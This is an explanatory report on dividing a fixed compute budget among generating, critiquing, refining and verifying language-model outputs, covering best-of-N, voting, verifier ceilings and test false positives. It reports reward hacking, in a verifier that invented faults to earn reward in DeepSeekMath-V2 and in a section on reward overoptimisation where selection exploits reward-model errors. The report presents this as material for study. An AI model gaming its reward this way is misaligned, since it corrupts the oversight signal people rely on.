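# Dividing a fixed compute budget between generating, critiquing, refining and verifying AI outputs

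## What does an oversight pipeline spend its compute on?

An oversight pipeline is a sequence of steps that produces a judgement of an AI system's output. Developers of large language models use these judgements to pick which of several answers a user receives and to decide which behaviour training should reinforce. Both uses need many judgements, and an expert may take hours to read a long proof or a large change to a program, so developers now hand much of the reading to other language models. Every call to a model takes compute, which is processing work done on specialised chips.

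A team with a fixed amount of compute can use it to generate more answers, write critiques of them, rewrite them, or check them more carefully. To divide the compute well, the team has to measure the gain from each use, because it depends on the task and the models. The team also has to count all the work involved, since published comparisons often leave some of it out.

### One task from start to finish

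*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a theorem-proving system that includes every stage of the pipeline. Given a competition problem that asks for a proof, the generator (the model that produces outputs) writes a candidate, which is a single complete output. A verifier then examines the candidate. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores candidates, including a suite of software tests. When the verifier is a language model or a person, it is usually called a judge.

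Here the verifier is a language model. It writes a critique of the proof's faults, then gives the proof a score: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has small errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. Shao and colleagues noticed that a verifier could get full reward in training by giving the right score but inventing the faults, so they trained another model to check whether the alleged faults exist. That model's rating of critique quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the verifier's proof scores became no more accurate.

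The next step is refinement, in which the generator receives a proof with a critique and writes a new version. The score at the end of the chain is the supervision signal. During training, it serves as the reward for reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring kinds of proof more likely. When working on a single problem, the system uses the score to choose which proof to output.

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues started with 64 proofs and had the model write 64 analyses checking each one, for a total of 4,096 before any rewriting. Each later round paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses to produce 512 revised proofs. This continued for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 of its checks. Mathematicians who marked the results credited the system with five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 of 120 points on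 the 2024 Putnam competition.

We cannot tell from those marks whether 64 proofs with 64 checks each was a good split. Starting with 128 proofs and 32 checks each would have required the same number of checks and 64 more proofs, and it might have done better or worse. Finding out would require a compute-matched comparison that counts everything each arrangement uses, including critiques and checks.

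### How a pipeline picks one answer

Many experiments use a shorter chain, in which the generator writes N candidates and a rule picks one. Best-of-N keeps the candidate with the highest verifier score. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, uses no verifier and returns the most common final answer. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares both methods on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers. A single answer from the 32-billion-parameter generator was right 51.9% of the time. With 32 candidates per problem, best-of-N reached 60.8% and majority voting 66.6%.

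Voting does well on short-answer tasks because correct answers tend to recur. Best-of-N can select a single wrong answer that happens to score highly, and more candidates make this more likely. But voting only works when answers can match, and two good essays will almost never match word for word, so outside short-answer tasks a verifier usually has to choose the output.

Coverage, often called pass@N, is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. If each candidate is independently correct with probability *p*, coverage is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. This formula applies to each task separately. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives the example of a generator that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest. With two candidates per task, its average coverage is one half, but the formula gives three quarters if *p* is set to the average success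 rate of one half.

A user receives one answer, so coverage (the probability that at least one candidate is correct) is only an upper limit on the pipeline's accuracy. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) splits the accuracy of the returned answer into *A* = *C* × *r*, where *C* is coverage and *r* is the probability of picking a correct candidate when one exists. A verifier that accepts some wrong candidates can also limit accuracy, however many candidates are generated. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula for this limit.

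Verifiers differ enormously in how much compute they use. A discriminative verifier reads a candidate once and returns a number. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before the verdict, as the one in DeepSeekMath-V2 does, so a pipeline can sample it several times on the same candidate and combine the verdicts. Montgomery and colleagues compared the two by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps in a neural network. Writing 32 candidates took 2.0 × 10^16 FLOPs. Scoring all 32 with a discriminative verifier added 4.1 × 10^14, or 2%. Having a generative verifier check each candidate once added 3.1 × 10^16, more than 1.5 times the compute used to write the candidates.

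### What counts as a better signal

When a team doubles the compute it uses for checking and reports that the signal improved, it could be referring to any of three measures. Selection accuracy is the share of tasks on which the pipeline's chosen answer is correct. Labelling accuracy is the share of correct verdicts on a fixed set of answers. Training value is how good a model becomes after training on the verdicts. The same extra compute can greatly improve one of these measures without improving another.

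Labelling accuracy and selection accuracy are often correlated. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a test for reward models, which are verifiers that learn to score answers from examples of better and worse ones. Most of the test requires a model to rank one correct answer above three incorrect ones. The researchers then had 113 reward models each choose among 16 candidates on seven other benchmarks. The models' test scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices.

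A reward model's test score was a weaker guide to its value in training. Malik and colleagues trained one language model separately with each of 17 reward models, using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Reward models with test scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results. Some of the highest scorers hardly helped, apparently because they were built from a different base model than the language model being trained. A team would have had much more reason to use a more accurate reward model for choosing answers for users than for training that language model.

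More accurate labels can even be less useful for training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges mark answers to open-ended medical and science questions against a list of criteria, using either true-or-false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10. With the stronger of the two judges, the ratings matched the reference labels less often than the verdicts in all four settings, but training on the ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons.

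The likely reason is that the training algorithm samples eight answers to a question and learns from the differences between their rewards. It learns nothing from eight equal rewards, and a ten-point scale produces fewer ties. Experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) are consistent with this. The spread of the rewards correlated strongly with how much training raised them, while accuracy alone sometimes did not.

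The seven gains Zhang and colleagues found were small, between 0.005 and 0.032 on scores with a maximum of 1. Their reference labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models, so "accurate" on these questions means "in agreement with stronger judges". Still, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the same pattern in creative writing. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed labels, but judges that answered at once trained better models in seven of eight matched settings.

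### The budget and the marginal rule

The compute that a pipeline uses on one task is a sum of counts times unit costs:

*B* = *n*_g·*c*_g + *n*_c·*c*_c + *n*_r·*c*_r + *n*_v·*c*_v + *c*_0

The four products stand for generated candidates, critiques, refinements and verifications, and *c*_0 covers coordination. The counts depend on one another. A pipeline that checks each of N candidates M times needs N × M verifications, so each extra candidate adds M more. Some components also have a one-off cost, which the team has to spread over all the tasks that benefit. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, a cheap judge needed 500 labelled responses, at about $2.43, and could then serve later training runs without new labels.

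The marginal rule for dividing *B* is to spend the next unit of compute where it brings the largest gain. At the best division, moving compute from one stage to another can't raise accuracy, so the last unit spent on each stage brings the same gain, as long as the quantities can vary smoothly. Zhao and Ren turn this into a stopping rule that adds candidates only while the accuracy of the delivered answer rises by more than a chosen amount per extra FLOP. *Odds Law* (2026) uses the same condition with log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), in place of accuracy. Going from 90% to 95% is the same gain in accuracy as going from 50% to 55%, but nearly four times the gain in log-odds.

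Emadi has an example with invented numbers that shows the rule at work. Read one unit of its costs as 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and the budget is 12,000 tokens. A candidate costs 1,000 tokens and is correct with probability 0.2. A cheap selector costs 100 tokens per candidate and finds a correct candidate, if there is one, with probability 0.65. A stronger selector costs 800 tokens per candidate and succeeds with probability 0.95. Starting from the cheap selector, the next purchase could be another candidate or the better selector:

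| Candidates so far | Next purchase | Extra tokens | Gain in accuracy | Gain per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One more candidate | 1,100 | 0.083 | 0.076 |
| 2 | Stronger selector | 1,400 | 0.108 | 0.077 |
| 6 | One more candidate | 1,100 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| 6 | Stronger selector | 4,200 | 0.221 | 0.053 |

With two candidates, adding another and switching to a stronger selector are almost equally good uses of compute. With six, the stronger selector is clearly better, because the existing candidates already provide most of what a seventh could add. Spending the whole budget on candidates produces ten of them and an accuracy of 0.580, while six candidates with the stronger selector reach 0.701 using slightly less compute.

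The example assumes that a selector does equally well with any number of candidates, which is doubtful in real pipelines. Some additional steps also do nothing until another follows. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, point out that a vote between two answers cannot improve on the first, because the two either agree or tie, and a tie leaves the first in place. A third answer can break the tie. Anyone who applied the rule one candidate at a time would stop at one and miss any gain from three, so it is safer to evaluate several additions together.

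The rule is harder to apply to work that nobody can grade with confidence, because it requires a measured gain in accuracy. In mathematics or programming, an answer key or a test suite provides that measurement, but for an open-ended report the gain is a judge's estimate, which includes the judge's errors.

### Three ways to miscount

Emadi reviewed studies of how AI systems improve with more resources and found three recurring mismatches between what the studies measured and what a team needs to know to set a budget.

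Some studies count a task as solved if any of the system's answers is correct, so their results leave out errors in choosing among those answers. Yang and colleagues had the language model GLM-5 write three programs for each of 100 programming tasks and then pick one itself. At least one program was correct on 88 tasks, but the model submitted a correct one on only 55. On 27 of the other 33, it returned no valid choice. Submitting whichever program passed the most public examples (the sample inputs and outputs that come with a task) would have solved 87 tasks.

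Other studies give the system information that it would lack in use. Emadi's main example is a 2025 study by Snell and colleagues, who showed that the best way to spend compute on a mathematics question depends on how hard the question is. For their headline comparison, they sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty using the answer key, which a deployed system would not have. They also tried sorting by a trained verifier's scores, and those results are more relevant to a team.

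The same study left the compute used to sort questions by difficulty out of its accounts. Either sorting method took 2,048 sampled answers per question, eight times as many as the 256 candidates in the study's largest searches. Snell and colleagues reported that their method matched best-of-N's accuracy with up to four times less compute. By Emadi's test, a saving holds as long as the cheaper method's omitted compute exceeds the other method's by no more than the saving itself. The study does not give the figures needed for that test, so the saving is neither confirmed nor refuted for a real deployment.

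Studies often leave out the compute used for judging. Yang and colleagues list eleven earlier controlled studies, seven of which used a judge to select answers. By their count, only two of the seven counted the judge's calls in the same budget as generation. Even that is debatable, because they place Snell and colleagues among the five that did not, while Emadi notes that the 2025 edition of Snell and colleagues' paper doubles its figure for inference compute in one comparison to account for the verifier.

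### Tokens, FLOPs, latency and price

The budget can be measured in tokens, FLOPs, seconds or dollars, and the choice of unit may change how two uses of it rank. Tokens are the easiest to count, but the compute per token depends on the model. A model performs roughly two FLOPs per parameter for each token, so a token from the 32-billion-parameter generator of Montgomery and colleagues takes about 21 times as much compute as a token processed by their 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. Counting only output tokens would leave out the verifier's compute entirely, since it generates no tokens.

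Latency, the time until the answer arrives, depends on how much can run in parallel. On one Nvidia H100 chip, Montgomery and colleagues measured 273 seconds for a single candidate and 288 seconds for four. A revision cannot start until the draft is finished. If the revision takes about as long as the draft, the two together use half the tokens of four parallel candidates but take nearly twice as long. The latency advantage of running candidates in parallel shrinks as the chip fills up, and 32 candidates took 1,434 seconds.

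Checking also takes a different share of the time than of the FLOPs. Scoring those 32 candidates with the discriminative verifier took 1.66 seconds, about 0.1% of the time it took to write them, but 2% of the FLOPs, because a chip can process all the tokens of a finished text at once but has to write new text one token at a time. During training, a faster judge can save less time overall than its own speedup suggests. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a low-compute judge used 2.33 hours of judging time and a generative one used 24.98, but the whole run sped up by less than that ratio because the calls to the judge ran in parallel and the rest of the training still took time.

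A pipeline's cost in dollars also depends on the seller's pricing. Yang and colleagues paid $1.20 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its peak rate and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. On 60 competition mathematics problems, three Flash answers and a judgement by Flash cost $0.176 per problem and got 52 right, while a single Opus answer cost $0.103 and got 57 right. At half the peak rate, roughly what DeepSeek charges off-peak, the same Flash tokens would cost $0.088 per problem, making the Flash arrangement cheaper than Opus but still less accurate.

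## When do more candidate outputs stop helping?

Drawing more candidates keeps raising the chance that at least one is correct, often up to thousands of candidates. The accuracy of the returned answer usually levels off much sooner, because the verifier has to pick out a correct candidate and doesn't become more reliable as the number of candidates grows. With some verifiers, accuracy falls as more candidates are added.

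### How far coverage rises

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from small open models. On 128 problems from MATH, a set of mathematics questions with short answers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 82.9% coverage with 100 answers and 98.44% with 10,000. On competitive programming problems, coverage for the even smaller Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one program to 7.1% with 10,000. In many of their experiments, the logarithm of coverage followed a power law in the number of samples. Exceptions included a family of models that solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 tries.

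When a test suite can recognise a correct answer, every gain in coverage means more solved tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But the 56% result relied on the same tests to select a fix and to judge whether it was correct, and a developer with a new bug rarely has such tests.

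Several samples from a cheap model can also cost less than one sample from an expensive model. Using the same agent software for both, Brown and colleagues paid $10.80 for five DeepSeek attempts at every issue and solved 29.6% of them. One attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%. The better model depended on the task, though. At equal FLOPs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on MATH, but the larger model almost always did better on competitive programming.

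The MATH problems had no test suite, so the pipeline had to pick an answer by majority vote or with a reward model. Going from 100 to 10,000 answers improved the accuracy of these methods by less than one point at best, from 40.50% to 41.41%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reanalyzes the same data and reports majority-vote accuracy of about 43% and coverage of 98%, so for over half the problems, the vote failed to select a correct answer that had been generated.

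### The ceiling set by the verifier

A short formula shows where the gains stop when a verifier accepts or rejects each candidate. Suppose the generator solves a task with probability *p*. The verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability *t*, its true positive rate, and a wrong one with probability *f*, its false positive rate. The pipeline draws N candidates and returns a random one of those the verifier accepts, or nothing if it accepts none.

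A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability *a* = *tp*. It is accepted, rightly or wrongly, with probability *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*). An accepted candidate is therefore correct with probability *a*/*s*. The random choice among accepted candidates uses no further information about them, so this probability is the same whether there are two of them or two hundred. If the candidates are independent, at least one gets through with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^N. Multiplying the two gives the probability of returning a correct answer:

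*S*_N = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^N)

The proof in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also covers mixtures of generators. It assigns each candidate a random arrival time and picks the earliest accepted one, which is equivalent to choosing at random among the accepted candidates. A pipeline that checks candidates one at a time and stops at the first acceptance therefore has the same accuracy, and Emadi derives the same formula for it. Such a pipeline saves compute by stopping early but takes longer than drawing all the candidates in parallel.

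As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and accuracy approaches *a*/*s*, the precision ceiling. The ceiling depends only on *p*, *t* and *f*, so extra candidates cannot raise it. Expressed as odds, the ceiling equals the generator's odds of being right, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by *t*/*f*. Halving the false positive rate therefore doubles the odds. The candidate after the Nth adds *a*(1 − *s*)^N to accuracy, so the gains shrink geometrically.

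If a task has *p* = 0.2 and two checks both have *t* = 0.9, the ceiling on accuracy is 0.69 with a check that accepts 10% of wrong answers and 0.82 with one that accepts 5%. Generating and checking a candidate takes 1 unit of compute with the first check and 2 units with the second.

| Budget | Candidates with cheap check | Accuracy | Candidates with better check | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
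| 8 | 8 | 0.63 | 4 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.69 | 8 | 0.71 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.69 | 16 | 0.80 |

With 8 units of compute, the low-compute check gives better results, because the stronger check leaves the pipeline with no accepted candidate 37% of the time, compared with 9% for the low-compute one. At 16 units, the stronger check gives better results. Doubling the budget again, to 32 units, adds almost 0.10 to the result with the stronger check but less than 0.01 with the low-compute check, which is already at its ceiling.

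These figures are for a pipeline that spends its whole budget on every task. If it stops at the first accepted candidate, the lower-compute arrangement with a limit of 32 candidates uses 3.8 units on average, and the better one with a limit of 16 uses 8.9. A team that pays for average use would then choose between an accuracy of 0.69 at 3.8 units and 0.80 at 8.9, a much less obvious choice than the one in the last row of the table.

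### Filtering a single attempt

False positives matter little when there are few candidates. They lower the success rate by at most *Nf*(1 − *p*) compared with an otherwise identical verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. With a single candidate they cause no loss, since a wrong answer cannot displace a right one. False negatives do the most damage with a single candidate, where the formula gives *S*_1 = *tp*, which is below *p* whenever the verifier rejects any correct answers.

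*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of software issues. A coding agent resolved 32.5% of the issues with one attempt each. The rate fell to 25.1% when the pipeline submitted only patches that a language-model verifier scored at 0.5 or higher, because the filter rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. The paper's planning method, which sets the threshold from a small labelled sample, used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

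That comparison treats a missing patch and a wrong patch as equally bad. In many settings a wrong patch is worse, because somebody has to discover the fault and undo it. Emadi works out what this does to the value of another attempt. Let a correct answer be worth 1, no answer 0, and a wrong answer −*L*, and let an attempt cost *c*. If the verifier has rejected everything so far, one more attempt has an expected value of

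*a* − *L* × *f*(1 − *p*) − *c*

With the better check from the example, and ignoring compute use, this is 0.18 − 0.04*L*. It turns negative once a wrong answer does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. With the check that uses less compute, the limit is 2.25. Past these limits, the pipeline still returns more correct answers as N rises, but the harm from the additional wrong answers outweighs the good.

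### Hard tasks and shared failures

Like the formula for coverage, this one holds for a single task, so using an average solve rate across tasks can mislead. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that solve rate, ten attempts would give a coverage of 96%. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, the solve rates measured for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Most of its successes come from problems that it needs few attempts to solve.

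Variation in difficulty also changes the shape of the coverage curve. For a single task, the chance of having no correct candidate shrinks by a constant factor with each draw. If a set of tasks has solve rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share with no correct candidate after N draws is 1/(N + 1), so halving that share takes about twice as many candidates. This is one reason coverage can keep rising over thousands of candidates while each additional one adds very little.

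The late gains in coverage are also the hardest for a verifier to turn into correct answers. If the generator solves a task 1% of the time, 500 candidates give 99% coverage. The weaker check from the example would accept about five of the correct candidates and fifty of the wrong ones, so the pipeline would have about an 8% chance of returning a correct answer. The better check would raise that to only 15%. Such a task adds almost as much to coverage as one that is always solved, which partly explains the gap on MATH between coverage and the accuracy that selection could achieve.

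Adding a second generator helps less when different models fail on the same problems, as they tend to do. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80, and each model solves the same 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two added 1.6 points of coverage, compared with the gain of about 5 points expected if their failures were unrelated. Software agents built by different teams also share failures. In SWE-bench Verified, 26 of the 500 issues had not been resolved by any of the 175 submitted systems.

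The formula also assumes that, for a given task, the candidates' results are independent. But generators sometimes repeat themselves almost word for word, and a verifier that accepts one copy of a mistake will probably accept the others. Such duplicates could make the formula too optimistic, especially when N is large. Repeated judge calls on one answer have the same problem, which a later section discusses.

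### Tests that let wrong programs through

Software tests are among the best verifiers available, but they check only the cases their writers thought of. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how much this matters on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The tasks' original tests served as the verifier, and larger test suites that other researchers wrote later were used to judge whether programs were actually correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also wrongly converted each number to an integer, but it passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

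Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and then fail the larger suites. If a strong model's single attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted programs are, no amount of sampling will let the weak model catch up. This was true of several models in the study when compared with GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to wrong programs and looked for the best limit on the number of attempts, ignoring the cost of compute. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero.

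A simple model in the paper's appendix shows why the best number of attempts is so low. It uses figures from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval and divides tasks into easy ones (58% of the total), with a solve rate of 0.87, and hard ones, with a solve rate of 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The chance that a task is hard rises from 42% to 83% after the tests reject one program, and to 97% after they reject a second. These figures imply about 5.1 correct acceptances for each wrong one on the first attempt, 1.4 on the second and 0.7 on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the pipeline should stop after two rejections.

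The pattern is stronger for some models than others. With Llama 3.1 70B, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with more attempts, while with the Code Llama models it rose slowly and the best number of attempts was much higher. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. The tasks are short and easy by current standards, so the specific limits probably don't apply to today's models, but the argument about rejected attempts should apply wherever difficulty varies and tests are incomplete.

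### Stronger generators and false positives

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* includes a replication that uses the same programs, but its result looks like the opposite because it defines the false positive rate differently. The replication measures *f*, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. In the replication, *f* rose with the generator's ability, from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 models.

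The strong model's wrong programs are more likely to pass the tests, but a smaller share of its accepted programs can still be wrong, because it writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weak model solves 10% of tasks, the strong one solves 90%, and the tests accept all correct programs. With the measured false positive rates, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's. A plausible explanation for the difference in false positive rates is that a weak model's wrong programs often don't work at all, while a strong model's fail only on unusual inputs that a short test suite leaves out.

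A team that upgrades its generator therefore can't rely on its old measurement of the verifier. Suppose the new model raises *p* from 0.2 to 0.5, but *f* also rises from 0.05 to 0.20. The generator's odds of being right quadruple, but *t*/*f* falls to a quarter of its old value, so the precision ceiling stays at 0.82. The pipeline would reach that ceiling with fewer candidates, but more sampling wouldn't raise accuracy above it.

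Reward models show a similar effect for a different reason. In the same replication, 19 reward models scored answers to 500 MATH problems from two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted a larger share of wrong answers from the larger model than from the smaller one. After the thresholds were reset separately for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is what chance would produce. The reward models had been giving higher scores to all of the larger model's answers, right or wrong, and resetting the threshold corrects for that. Test suites have no such threshold, so correcting the effect there requires more tests.

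### Keeping the highest score

Best-of-N has no threshold, so it always returns an answer. In the SWE-bench experiment, it did better than every fixed threshold with two or more attempts, by 4.4 points at 16 attempts. Its limit as N grows depends on how often the very highest-scoring candidates are right, rather than how often accepted candidates are right in general.

Combining the scores of many weak verifiers can select answers better or worse than judges do, depending on the benchmark. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compares judges with Weaver, a method of this kind. On MATH, picking the answer with the highest Weaver score was right on 86% to 93% of problems, depending on the number of candidates (N), against about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method was right on only about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call per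 candidate.

The simplest mathematical case is one in which quality and score both follow a bell curve. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give a short proof of what best-of-N gains there. Measure each candidate's true quality *G* and its score *P* in standard deviations from their averages, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then quality splits into a part that the score captures and a part that it misses:

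*G* = ρ*P* + √(1 − ρ²) × *Z*

Here *Z* is random noise that averages zero and is unrelated to the scores. The pipeline picks the candidate with the highest *P*. Because that choice depends only on the scores, the chosen candidate's *Z* still averages zero, so the candidate's expected quality is ρ times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve.

That maximum grows slowly. It is about 1.54 standard deviations for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, and it approaches √(2 ln N) for large N. A scorer with a correlation of 0.5 gets half these gains, so it needs nearly 600 candidates to match what a perfect scorer gets from 10. A common shortcut, N^(1/ρ²), gives 10,000. It holds only for very large N, and Reddy and Karmakar found that it overstated the number needed by up to 24 times in the range that pipelines normally use.

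Real verifiers deviate from this rule in both directions. In an artificial programming task, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved 0.32 of a perfect verifier's result at N = 4,096. On real programming problems, language-model judges had a correlation of about 0.12 but achieved 0.74 of the perfect result at N = 32. The rule fails because correlation measures the fit across all candidates, while the choice depends on the order of the few at the top. When Reddy and Karmakar estimated the relationship from rankings instead, they predicted the judges' results with a median error of about 4%.

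### When more candidates make the answer worse

In the bell-curve case, a larger N always helps, at least slightly. In practice, quality can rise for a while and then fall as the pipeline selects more strongly for a high score. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings were too expensive to collect at that scale, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then used the smaller models to select answers and the gold model to score the selected answers.

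For best-of-N, the gold score followed a simple curve:

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(log N − (N − 1)/N)

The quantity under the root is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the generator ordinarily writes. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score rises until *d* = α/(2β) and then falls. Because *d* grows slowly with N, from about 2.4 at 1,000 candidates to 3.2 at 60,000, it can take many more candidates for the decline to appear. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using data up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it predicted the results well in an experiment with up to 60,000.

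Selecting with larger reward models, or with ones trained on more comparisons, led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at about the same divergence. Reinforcement learning against the same reward models also made the gold score rise and then fall, but along a different curve.

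Ordinary noise in the scores can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues point out that if a score is the true quality plus independent bell-curve noise, a higher score always means higher expected quality. A decline requires errors concentrated among the highest scores. For example, a reward model might have a flaw that hardly affects its average accuracy but makes one bad answer in every thousand candidates outscore everything else. Such an answer wins 1% of the time with 10 candidates, 63% of the time with 1,000, and nearly always with 5,000.

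Reddy and Karmakar reproduced the decline in a setting simple enough to check every answer by running it. The task was to find a four-step arithmetic program that matched eight examples. One verifier ran the programs, while the other was a crude statistical model that scored programs only by which steps they contained. Choosing by running the programs raised the share of examples matched from 0.08 with one candidate to 0.83 with 2,048. With the crude verifier, the share actually matched peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, although the verifier's scores kept rising. In a richer version of the task, results levelled off but did not fall, so overoptimisation isn't inevitable even with a poor verifier.

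### Choosing N for an imperfect reward model

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on how well any selection method can do with a flawed reward model. The limit depends on the reward model's typical error, ε (its root mean squared error on the generator's ordinary answers), and on how rarely the generator writes good answers. To measure rarity, they divide the probability that an ideal policy gives an answer by the probability that the generator gives it, and average this ratio over the ideal policy's answers. If the ideal policy writes only the best 1% of what the generator would write, the ratio is 100. For any selection method, there are then cases in which it falls short of the ideal by at least ¼ × √100 × ε, or 2.5 times the typical error, however much compute it uses.

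Best-of-N can come close to this limit if the generator gives enough probability to every good answer and N is well chosen. Beyond a certain N, it provably gets worse. In tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose and then fell as candidates were added. Huang and colleagues propose accepting candidates at random, with a probability that rises with the score, while limiting how far the scores can shift the choice away from the generator's usual answers. This method's accuracy did not fall as N grew. A team still has to tune the strength of the limit, but a poor choice of N does much less harm.

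The best N also depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a law in which the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the divergence that Gao and colleagues used. For best-of-N, K is roughly log N − 1. More candidates help while K is below log M. Once K exceeds log M, the reward model has no more information to add, and raising N further risks selecting for its errors.

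They tested the data part of the law by training reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a larger reward model supplying the labels. For each model, they found the best N up to 8,192. The peak gain fitted √log M closely, though log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Either way, the gain grows slowly with more data. √log M rises by only 40% across that 500-fold increase in comparisons.

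With essays or research plans, a team has only its verifier's scores to go by, and those can keep rising after quality has peaked. Checking the verifier on a random sample of outputs doesn't solve this, because the errors that matter are in the rare outputs the verifier scores highest. The team would need experts to grade those top-scoring outputs at several values of N, such as 4, 16 and 64 candidates, and would then stop adding candidates at the point where the experts no longer see an improvement.

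## How should compute be divided between candidates and written verifications?

On questions with short answers, a team with a small compute budget does best to use it all on generating candidates and take a majority vote. Written verifications by a generative verifier become worthwhile once extra votes stop changing the result. That point depends on the length and accuracy of the verifications, and published estimates of it range from about 35 candidates' worth of compute per question to about a thousand. Proofs, essays and most programs have no short answers to count, so choosing between even two candidates requires some kind of check.

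### What a verified candidate costs

Verification appears to need little compute when studies compare it with voting at an equal number of candidates. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve MATH problems and a fine-tuned copy of the model check the solutions. The checker wrote 32 verifications of each candidate, and the pipeline kept the candidate with the highest average score. This method needed a quarter as many candidates to match majority voting.

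That comparison leaves out the compute used for checking. Suppose a solution takes *T* tokens, a verification is λ times as long, and the model has *P* parameters. At two FLOPs per parameter for each token, *S* candidates with *V* verifications each take 2*PT* × *S*(1 + λ*V*) FLOPs. The generator and the verifier are the same size, so 2*PT* is the same for every arrangement, and the cost in units of one solution is

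*C* = *S*(1 + λ*V*)

A majority vote uses no verifications (*V* = 0), so its compute is *S*, the number of candidates. With the fine-tuned verifier, each verification takes twice as much compute as generating a candidate (λ = 2), so one candidate with 32 verifications takes as much compute as 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 unverified candidates. Verifying a quarter as many candidates 32 times each therefore takes about 16 times as much compute as the majority vote.

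The formula is approximate. Singhi and colleagues calculated λ from their length limits, 1,024 tokens for a solution and 2,048 for a verification, rather than from measured lengths. They also left out the verifier's input tokens, which can add a lot to the total. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a verifier that checks solutions step by step used 44,761 output tokens and 71,628 input tokens per problem. The generator, Qwen3-14B, used 5,284 output tokens and 795 input tokens per solution. Verification therefore took as many tokens per problem as generating about 8 solutions for a vote if only output counts, or about 19 if input counts too.

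Both methods in that study could decline to answer. Of the 105 answers the verifier approved, 92 were right, compared with 29 of 35 for an eight-candidate vote. The difference would have disappeared if two more of the vote's 35 answers had been right.

### When verification overtakes voting

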